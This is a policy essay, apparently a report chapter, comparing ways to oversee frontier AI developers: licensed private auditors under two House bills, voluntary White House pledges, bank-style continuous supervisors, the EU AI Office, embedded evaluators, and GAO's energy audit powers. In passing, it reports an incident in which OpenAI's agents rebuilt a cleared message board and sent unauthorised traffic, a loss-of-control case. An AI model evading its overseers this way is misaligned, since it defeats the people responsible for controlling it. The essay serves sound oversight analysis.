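Financial auditors have detailed rules for most of what they check, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. An inspector can read the audit file and check whether the auditor applied the rule. AI auditors have few rules that precise, so an inspector would often have to decide whether the auditor's judgment was reasonable. The inspecting body would need nearly as much expertise as the auditors, so governments would still face part of the recruitment problem that private auditing was supposed to solve.

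### The two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prepared the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both texts would create federally licensed private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Both apply to developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, but they differ in many other ways.

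| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of CAISI | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the IVO examines | Compliance with the law, and whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Whether the safeguards are adequate |
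| Frequency | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Publication | CAISI summarises findings across audits | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk | Seven days, to the Attorney General | 72 hours, to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
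| Expiry | After three years | None |

The FRONTIER Act has a second tier for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would need a competent third party, licensed or not, to audit their compliance with their own published safety rules each year. The largest developers would need both audits. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the spending test focuses the bill on a handful of companies and spares startups. However, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that spent $20 billion on a model and kept it for internal use, with almost no sales, would need neither audit.

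Both texts have strong access rules. A developer must give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. It may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in the report. A developer that refused access could face the daily penalty. Private auditors can therefore have statutory access, as a public auditor could.

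Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any failings, and the IVO has another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

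Regardless of the auditor, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in the June draft. Both texts define such incidents to include loss of control of a model, with no exception for models under evaluation. Both would therefore probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which did not trigger a mandatory report under California's law.

The standard the IVO must apply is harder to defend. It must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An SAI would normally leave that judgment to politicians, because it depends on how much danger a society should accept in return for useful technology.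 Under the bill, a private firm would make it first, using methods the Under Secretary had approved.

The FRONTIER Act also supplies the veto that Khan found missing from OpenAI's blueprint, but gives it to the Secretary of Commerce rather than the auditor. After a referral from an IVO, or on other evidence, the Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would generally last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

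The June draft protects workers from retaliation if they report violations of federal AI law to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or their own managers, but it does not list IVOs. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An IVO could demand interviews with staff under either text, but the access rules would not stop a manager from punishing an employee for volunteering information.

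One provision would give GAO, the US SAI, a role in overseeing the market for auditors. The Comptroller General would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and whether they are independent of the AI industry. GAO would not have a mandate to audit the developers.

The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Industry had already resisted the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

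### The White House Accord

President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and chose voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies agreed to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, and accept both third-party assessments and reviews by an independent board committee.

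The accord had no deadlines or means of enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

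Auditors need criteria, but the companies' minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Unless the auditors help set the criteria, they will measure each company against standards it wrote while it was already their client.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as only the start of what the companies would do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves important questions open.

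Speed is probably the best argument for the accord. If the companies keep their word, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one received its licence. The first report could come as late as six months after that, or about two years after the bill became law.

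Critics reply that companies can abandon voluntary commitments when keeping them becomes expensive. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. In *Schellman CEO*, the commercial auditor Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another argues that without rules, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't.

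Both critics would benefit from rules that kept weaker competitors out, and Desai's firm already sells AI assurance. But they are right that a developer required only to hire "an external auditor" can choose the cheapest or the least curious one and still meet its deadline.

### When the client pays the auditor

Licensing would remove the least competent auditors, but it would not resolve the oldest objection to private auditing, which is that a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time, and the auditor knows it. In both House texts, the developer hires the IVO. Neither text specifies who pays, but the client normally does. For its separate compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act bars any financial interest between developer and auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still fear losing the next contract.

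The fear of losing a client should be greater in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. If five developers shared three auditors, losing one client could cost an auditor half its income from this work. The bill requires an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry before it gets a licence. This will be difficult for a specialist firm whose only large customers are AI developers.

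The threat of losing the licence pushes in the opposite direction. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception if the IVO identified the failing and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer ignored it. The June draft had no such exception, so an auditor could have lost its licence because a client refused its advice. The exception rewards auditors for finding problems, although it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences.

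Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to work carefully. Investors who lose money can often sue a careless financial auditor, but both House texts make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few firms would apply for a licence, because damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the immunity leaves the Under Secretary, a political appointee, as the main check on a careless auditor.

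Brundage and colleagues accept that having clients pay their auditors is a problem and call for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and its auditors. Three other reforms would change the relationship between auditor and client more directly.

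Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep the same client. The auditor has less to gain from pleasing a company it will lose anyway, and the next auditor may discover what it missed. US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay. Rotating firms would be harder in AI, because there may be only a few qualified firms and each would need months to learn how a new developer works.

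If the regulator assigns the auditor, a developer can't threaten to replace the auditor. But the regulator could assign a lenient auditor to a company it favours. Drawing lots among the qualified firms would reduce that risk, if enough of them had no conflicts of interest.

With pooled fees, every developer pays into a common fund, and the regulator pays the auditors from it at set rates. The PCAOB's budget already comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, although each company still pays its own auditor directly. Pooling works best with assignment, because an auditor paid from a fund would still want to please a client that could choose someone else. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, combined pooling and assignment with spot checks of the auditors' work, and produced more truthful reports.

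Neither House text requires any of the three reforms. The Under Secretary could perhaps introduce rotation through the conflict-of-interest rules, but assignment would probably need an amendment, because the bill requires the developer to retain the auditor. A legislature that adopted both assignment and pooled fees would make the private auditor something close to a state contractor, much like the engineers in the bridge audit.

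## The case for a regulator with continuous supervision

A public auditor and a licensed private auditor would both examine a developer, report and leave. Some researchers think this is too slow for companies that can change a model within days. They propose continuous supervision, in which officials are assigned to one company for long periods and have constant access to it and the power to intervene. Regulators already supervise large banks and nuclear power plants this way.

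The Hugging Face attack supports the argument for continuous supervision. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board two days after the company cleared it, far too quickly for a six-monthly audit to catch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's account that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That detail also counts against supervision, because if engineers with full access missed the significance, a government official working alongside them might have missed it too.

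### Information and discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as strong information-gathering powers combined with discretion to act on what officials learn. The law would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on each company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings, without first opening a formal investigation.

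Supervisors' responses would depend on what they found. At first, they might only share good safety practices between developers or give informal advice. If a serious risk appeared, they could require changes to a model, delay its release or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Wills expects companies to cooperate because openness can earn them lighter treatment.

Discretion is useful where precise rules do not exist yet. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and having regulators closely oversee how developers apply them. Some regulators might have permanent desks in the developers' offices. An auditor needs criteria before starting work, whereas a supervisor can develop them case by case. However, companies will not always know in advance what the supervisor expects.

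Wills accepts that supervisors could also be arbitrary, overzealous or too deferential, and that the company secrets they hold would attract hackers. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would therefore use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could work. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions, but it is hard to be sure of the first when no country has tried a standing public auditor of AI developers.

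Michael Bennett describes what makes supervision continuous and "dedicated". Supervisors would rely on frequent reports and ongoing automated monitoring, and would add regular meetings, unscheduled checks and occasional deep examinations. If a safety test gave a surprising result, for example, they could try to reproduce it. The same team would stay with one company long enough to learn its technical systems, culture and key people.

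Bennett's main argument against relying on periodic reports is that companies can game them. A developer that knows which figures the regulator will ask for can improve those figures without becoming safer. Bennett also expects the most serious future risks to come from models that developers use internally, especially to build the next generation of AI, and testing before public release would come too late for those risks. This argument fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

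### How bank and nuclear supervisors work

In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to Bennett. Large banks send the Fed some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and the supervisors spend most of their time reviewing them. They also meet people throughout the bank, from board members to business specialists, and ask how they became comfortable with particular decisions.

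The Fed mainly checks whether a bank has sound processes for managing risk and leaves the bank to manage the risk. Its examiners look more closely at the underlying data if a question is especially important or they suspect the bank has misled them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, tends to place examiners permanently in the banks' offices, while UK regulators tend not to.

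At the Fed's ratio, supervising five frontier developers would require 75 to 100 dedicated supervisors, plus any specialists the teams shared. That is within Stein and colleagues' estimate that a public auditing body would need hundreds of staff.

Nuclear inspectors have a stronger reason to work on site, because much of what they check is physical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its resident inspector programme in 1978 and has long kept at least two inspectors at each site, or more than 100 across the 54 plants that Bennett counts. Inspectors can enter the control room, read the operators' logs and watch workers test the safety equipment. The NRC grades the inspectors' findings by risk, from green to red. It carries out more inspections at plants with worse grades, and in the most serious cases it can order a plant to shut down.

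Supervisors who stay at one company too long may start to see problems as the company does. The NRC has traditionally limited a posting to seven years. For finance and AI, Bennett cites safeguards from Wills's full article, including a move to another company at least every five years and a wait of several years before supervisors can work for a company they oversaw. But each move loses some of the company-specific knowledge that dedicated supervision is meant to build.

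Another safeguard is the horizontal examination, in which supervisors study one subject at several companies. Bank regulators used these more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that regulators had watched individual banks and neglected the risks between them. An AI supervisor could compare developers in the same way.

Bennett doubts that AI supervisors would need permanent desks at developers' offices, since most of their work would be digital. But they should examine a model's internals on the company's premises, so that nobody has to copy the weights.

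### Supervisors who waited too long

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. In a review of its own supervision published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash and its exposure to rising interest rates, but they considered its management satisfactory until 2022. They were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank collapsed.

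The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had moved too slowly on the problems they did find. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised the bank, although such directors have no role in supervision. All of this could have happened without a corrupt examiner, because a policy of going easier on banks can delay action just as capture would.

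The Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it never used its strongest power and that the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that its powers also needed strengthening.

An AI supervisor would probably find it even harder to decide when to act. Bank supervisors have widely accepted measures of risk, and nuclear regulators can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. Frontier models have no comparable measure. If the supervisor's superiors demanded strong proof before delaying a release, the supervisor might not have it until after an accident.

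AI companies could also capture their supervisors in the two ways Bennett describes. Material capture works through incentives, such as the hope of a much better-paid job at the company. Cultural capture happens when officials adopt the outlook of the people they meet every day, especially if those people are prestigious. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality in exchange for cooperation, which makes either kind hard for outsiders to detect.

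### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the closest thing to an AI supervisor with legal powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which also cover foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Developers have had to follow the rules since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the provisions that give the Commission these powers.

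| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request a developer's documentation and other information it needs to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and demand access to the model for that purpose |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
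| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine developers that refuse access or give misleading information, without first having to prove that a model is dangerous.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, had to answer additional questions about their duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

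The office has many of a supervisor's powers but too few staff to watch each company constantly. Shortly before enforcement began, the responsible unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if all 36 worked only on five frontier developers, there would be about seven per company, less than half the size of one of the Fed's bank teams in 2014. After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

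### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. It often tests them before release, but only if the developer agrees. In the United States, CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that had signed by May 2026.

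Hatheway accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but doubts its independence, because CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI also concentrates on national security, so its tests leave out many risks that concern the public, such as threats to privacy. These limits would matter less if CAISI were one of several testers with a right to access the models. Currently, a company that dislikes the arrangement can leave it.

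The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release testing.

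Later that month it happened again, and the institute also stood to lose access to a new OpenAI model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House said the US government should review the models first because the companies were American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The dispute lasted only a few weeks. In October, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had confirmed that the institute would keep its early access.

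British officials may have had the expertise to test the models, but they had no right to demand access. They depended on the companies' consent and, in practice, the US government's. Giving a supervisor a statutory right of access could at least have made a refusal unlawful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to embed a team of independent outside evaluators and give them ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

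Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has workspace, company equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require some redactions.

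METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it described which important evidence was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of material they cannot check.

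In November, Amodei (2026) proposed putting embedded evaluators into law. A law would stop companies from withdrawing the evaluators' access whenever they liked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, along with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing; a speed limit on self-improving AI; and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The essay appeared shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

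Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the evaluators but find the comparison with bank supervision incomplete. A bank cannot cut its supervisor's pay after a disagreement, and it knows the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Anthropic's September plan did not include such escalating powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a pooled fund and let them stop actions on a short, published list, such as training runs above a stated size. Contracts could give them this authority at first, and legislation could then make it last.

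In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. The company's interest in the result does not make its proposal a bad one. METR's staff can learn things at Anthropic that no British official could have learned from a model the company withheld. But METR has no public mandate, and Anthropic can still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

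### How a supervisor differs from an SAI

A supervisor and an auditor modeled on an SAI could have the same legal right to a developer's records. They would use them differently.

| | Continuous supervisor | SAI-style auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Watches all year and can step in during a training run | Carries out separate audits and usually looks back at what a company has done |
| Powers | Can order changes, delay a release, fine a company or revoke its licence | Reports findings and recommends changes |
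| Closeness | Keeps a team on one company for years | Sends a team for one audit, then moves it to another subject |
| Answers to | Usually a minister or an agency's leadership, with courts to review its orders | The legislature |
| Publication | Keeps most findings confidential | Publishes most findings |

The best reason to prefer a supervisor is that it can act quickly. If a safeguard fails during a training run, a supervisor can demand a pause that day, while an auditor without a veto can only tell the company and the legislature. The advantage disappears if the supervisor waits for more evidence, as the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank.

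A supervisor also shares responsibility for the decisions it permits, which is why the Lima Declaration objects to pre-audit. An SAI that had not approved any of the company's decisions could investigate an accident more freely, but it would know less about the company.

A supervisor that reports to the executive branch would be as exposed to political pressure as an auditor that does. An SAI would be better protected, but another body would have to turn its findings into orders.

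### An SAI that audits the supervisor

A legislature could use both. The supervisor would watch the developers and have the power to stop them, while the SAI would audit the supervisor and report to the legislature.

Suppose a supervisor's staff learn in March that a safeguard does not work, and the developer releases the model in June without repairing it. The SAI's auditors would read the supervisor's files to find out who knew, what they asked the developer to do, and why nobody delayed the release. They would also check how the supervisor had handled similar failures at other companies. If one developer always received more time than its competitors, that could be a sign of capture. This would be a performance audit of a public body, which SAIs already know how to do.

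US bank supervision already has this second layer. A 1978 law lets GAO audit the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and gives it access to their records on the banks they supervise. GAO cannot audit monetary policy, and it can examine an open bank on site only if the bank's regulator agrees in writing. Its public reports cannot identify an open bank. In 2019 GAO reviewed the OCC's safeguards against capture by large banks and concluded that the OCC could do more to reduce the risk.

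GAO also published a preliminary review of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision on the same day as the Fed's own. Having both was useful because the Fed was judging itself. GAO likewise found that supervisors had identified problems but failed to escalate them in time. It had recommended in 2011 that bank regulators consider additional triggers for early intervention, but the regulators had not added any, which shows that an SAI can identify slow supervision without being able to speed it up.

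The EU and the UK would need little new law to add this layer for AI. The European Court of Auditors already audits the Commission, so it could examine how well the AI Office uses its powers. The National Audit Office could do the same for the AI Security Institute's testing. In the US, the FRONTIER Act would have GAO report on the market for private auditors, but would not specifically require GAO to assess how well the Under Secretary supervises the developers.

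The auditors would still depend on what the supervisor had collected. If an understaffed AI Office never asked for a company's incident records, the European Court of Auditors could report the omission but could not tell whether the records contained anything alarming. A legislature could let the SAI inspect the developer's own files when it finds such a gap. The SAI would then again need statutory access to private records, but it would use that access only to test the supervisor's work, and a small team would be enough.

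## Whether a legislature can open private companies' records to a state auditor

An auditor of AI developers needs a legal right to see private records, whether it audits the companies directly or only checks a supervisor's work. The main objection to granting this right is that SAIs audit public money, while frontier developers mostly spend money from investors and customers. The US Code's *Investigating the use of public money* (2023) describes GAO's basic job in those terms, directing the Comptroller General to investigate how the government receives, pays out and uses public money. A safety test at a private company involves none of these activities.

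A legislature can give a supreme audit institution access to private companies' records, even though these institutions usually audit government spending. In the 1970s, the US Congress let GAO inspect the books of private energy companies, whether or not they had received federal money.

### The energy audit laws of 1974 and 1975

After the 1973 Arab oil embargo, the US government had to manage fuel shortages using figures that came largely from the oil companies. Many Americans suspected the companies of exaggerating the shortages, and officials could not easily disprove this.

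The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 created an energy agency and required GAO to monitor it. The act, as codified, also lets GAO request records from anyone who runs facilities in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption. But GAO could issue a subpoena (a legally binding demand for records) only after a congressional committee passed a resolution that named the companies and explained why the records were necessary. When Congress moved the agency's work to the new Department of Energy in 1977, it extended GAO's powers to the whole department.

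The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 removed the need for a committee's permission. It created "verification examinations", in which GAO tests the accuracy, reliability and adequacy of the information a company has supplied. The US Code's *Verification examinations* (2021) lists the companies that GAO can examine:

- Any company that must report energy information to the Department of Energy, the Department of the Interior or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.
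- Any company that produces, processes, refines, pipes or distributes energy, except at the retail level, if it has given energy information to a federal agency and the Comptroller General finds that an agency has used it. The company may have given the information voluntarily.
- Any oil company that produces, refines and markets petroleum. GAO can examine its financial information even if the company never gave it to an agency.

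None of these conditions mentions public money. A company comes under the law because of what it told the government or, if it is a big oil company, because of the business it is in.

GAO can start an examination itself, but it must carry one out if a House or Senate committee responsible for energy requests it, even without a vote of the full chamber. GAO then reports directly to the committee, which owns the report and the information behind it and decides under congressional rules whether to release them. An SAI that followed the Mexico Declaration would publish the report itself.

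The US Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* (2021) gives GAO three ways to obtain evidence. It can subpoena witnesses and documents. It can order a company to answer written questions or submit records, under oath if necessary. Its staff can also enter business premises at reasonable times, after showing their credentials and a written notice, to inspect the site, sample fuel stocks and copy records.

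Under the US Code's *Enforcement* (2021), a company that disobeys a written order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Comptroller General sets the penalty and sues to collect it. If a company ignores a subpoena, GAO can ask a court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The section provides no penalty for refusing to admit inspectors. The Comptroller General's power to set penalties has looked doubtful since 1986, when the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws.

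Congress understood that access would be of limited use if every company kept its books differently, so the 1975 act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ensure within two years that oil and gas producers followed common accounting practices. The act also barred GAO from running verification examinations on information filed under the act's programme for the energy efficiency of consumer products.

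### How GAO used the energy powers

GAO used the new power often enough in its first years to test it. In *GAO Work Involving Title V of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, Comptroller General Elmer Staats (1978) told Congress that GAO had requested information from 74 companies by the end of July 1978 and had audited records on site at 37. In testimony a month before that report appeared, however, GAO (1978) reported requests to more than 100 companies and on-site audits at over 30.

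GAO first had to find people who understood the industry. It recruited petroleum engineers, petroleum accountants, geologists and economists, and opened a small office in Houston. By July 1978 it had completed six studies that used the power, and four more were under way.

In one study, GAO tested what oil companies charged for shipping imported crude, a cost that federal rules let them pass on to customers. It questioned or rejected more than $26 million of the charges. That included about $1 million in accidental overcharges by five companies and $24 million that three companies had charged without support from either their own cost data or an industry-wide measure. Exxon, Getty and Mobil objected to parts of the report. GAO corrected some statements and data, but the total stayed at about $26 million. The energy agency had the power to check these charges itself but had given them low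 priority and had too few auditors.

In another study, GAO traced the foreign oil purchases of the five largest US oil companies to individual transactions and found the companies' reports generally accurate. Those companies accounted for 87% of the foreign purchases that US companies reported, so the government had good reason to trust most of its figures. An AI auditor could likewise give the government reason to trust developers' safety claims when they are true.

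In its coal study, GAO examined the reserve estimates of the 20 largest holders of federal coal leases. The companies estimated 10.5 billion tons of recoverable coal, while the US Geological Survey estimated 12.8 billion for the same leases. GAO and a consulting geologist recalculated the reserves for four leases from the evidence and found more coal than either estimate showed, because both had left out some seams. They concluded that neither set of estimates was reliable.

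No company refused outright, and GAO never needed a subpoena. Some were slow, at times for good reasons, such as records that were old or in a different form. As GAO explained in a May 1978 letter to a pipeline company, its staff first talked informally with knowledgeable company officials to find out which data existed, then put requests in writing. The companies cooperated knowing that GAO could compel them, so this is evidence about statutory access rather than voluntary disclosure.

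The study of the Trans-Alaska pipeline went worse. The pipeline company hired a law firm to answer requests from three groups of government auditors. GAO accepted this arrangement because a Senate committee needed data for its hearings. Staats wrote that the arrangement left GAO with "much uncertainty about the completeness and accuracy" of what it received. An AI developer could also use a law firm to answer requests from an auditor in a hurry, so a law should guarantee auditors direct access to the staff who keep the records.

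Staats judged the law satisfactory and asked for no further powers. He was assessing his own agency's work, but GAO's findings on shipping charges and coal support his judgment. Those findings are evidence only that the law was adequate for limited use, because GAO examined particular questions and never tried to check all energy data systematically. The powers remain in force, but the later record is harder to follow because in 1996 Congress ended GAO's duty to make annual reports on these examinations.

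### GAO's general subpoena power

GAO can also subpoena people outside the government, but the US Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* limits this power to records that GAO already has a right to see "by law or by agreement". Because a subpoena cannot create a new right of access, this power does not make a new AI law unnecessary.

GAO had neither kind of right to the answers when it asked AI companies about their training data for its 2024 study. If a company had signed an agreement giving GAO access to its test records and then withheld them, GAO could have issued a subpoena and gone to federal court, but a company could avoid that risk by not signing.

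Congress has sometimes authorised access to private records by public programme rather than by company. The Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General* reproduces a clause that lets GAO subpoena "any person" when it audits a programme under the Social Security Act, such as Medicare or Medicaid. GAO can use the clause to obtain records from a private hospital or its supplier, but only records that bear on the programme.

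### Private companies under Indian, British and Australian audit law

In India, the question reached the highest court. Private telecom companies paid the government a share of their revenue, including a licence fee of 6%, for the right to use radio spectrum. In 2010 the regulator told them to open their accounts to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of India's SAI. The companies accepted that their licences let the telecom ministry send auditors, but argued that the constitution did not let the SAI audit private companies that the state neither funded nor controlled.

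The Supreme Court of India ruled against the telecom companies on April 17, 2014. It reasoned that spectrum belongs to the people, and that Parliament should know what the state and the companies earn from it. Only the companies held the records that could show whether the government had received its full share. The judges also noted that officials sometimes act "hand in glove" with licence holders, which is a reason not to rely on the ministry that grants the licences to do the checking.

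Under the ruling, the companies had to hand over all the accounting records the rules required them to keep, but the SAI could use them only to check the government's share. The judges stated that this was not a statutory audit of the companies' accounts.

FICCI (2014), an Indian business federation, replied that the episode raised serious questions about the sanctity of contracts, and worried that the ruling would spread to other sectors. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, expected it to affect power, mining, roads, ports and airports, where companies also share revenue with the state or work in partnership with it. The government later told Parliament that Airtel, Vodafone and other large operators had supplied some revenue documents and were preparing more. The ruling came more than four years after the regulator's first request, a period in which an AI developer would have replaced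 its models several times.

In Britain, the state auditor can see some of a private company's records if the company has a government contract or grant, or performs certain public functions. Under the *Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000*, the head of the National Audit Office can see documents relating to a department's accounts at all reasonable times, and whoever holds them must explain them on request. A 2003 Treasury order under the same act extended this right to documents held by government contractors, subcontractors, grant recipients, private train operators and social landlords. For a contractor, however, the right covers only documents about the contract, and only for the financial audit of public accounts. The duty to explain would be valuable in auditing AI developers, because few outsiders could interpret a training log without help from the people who wrote the software.

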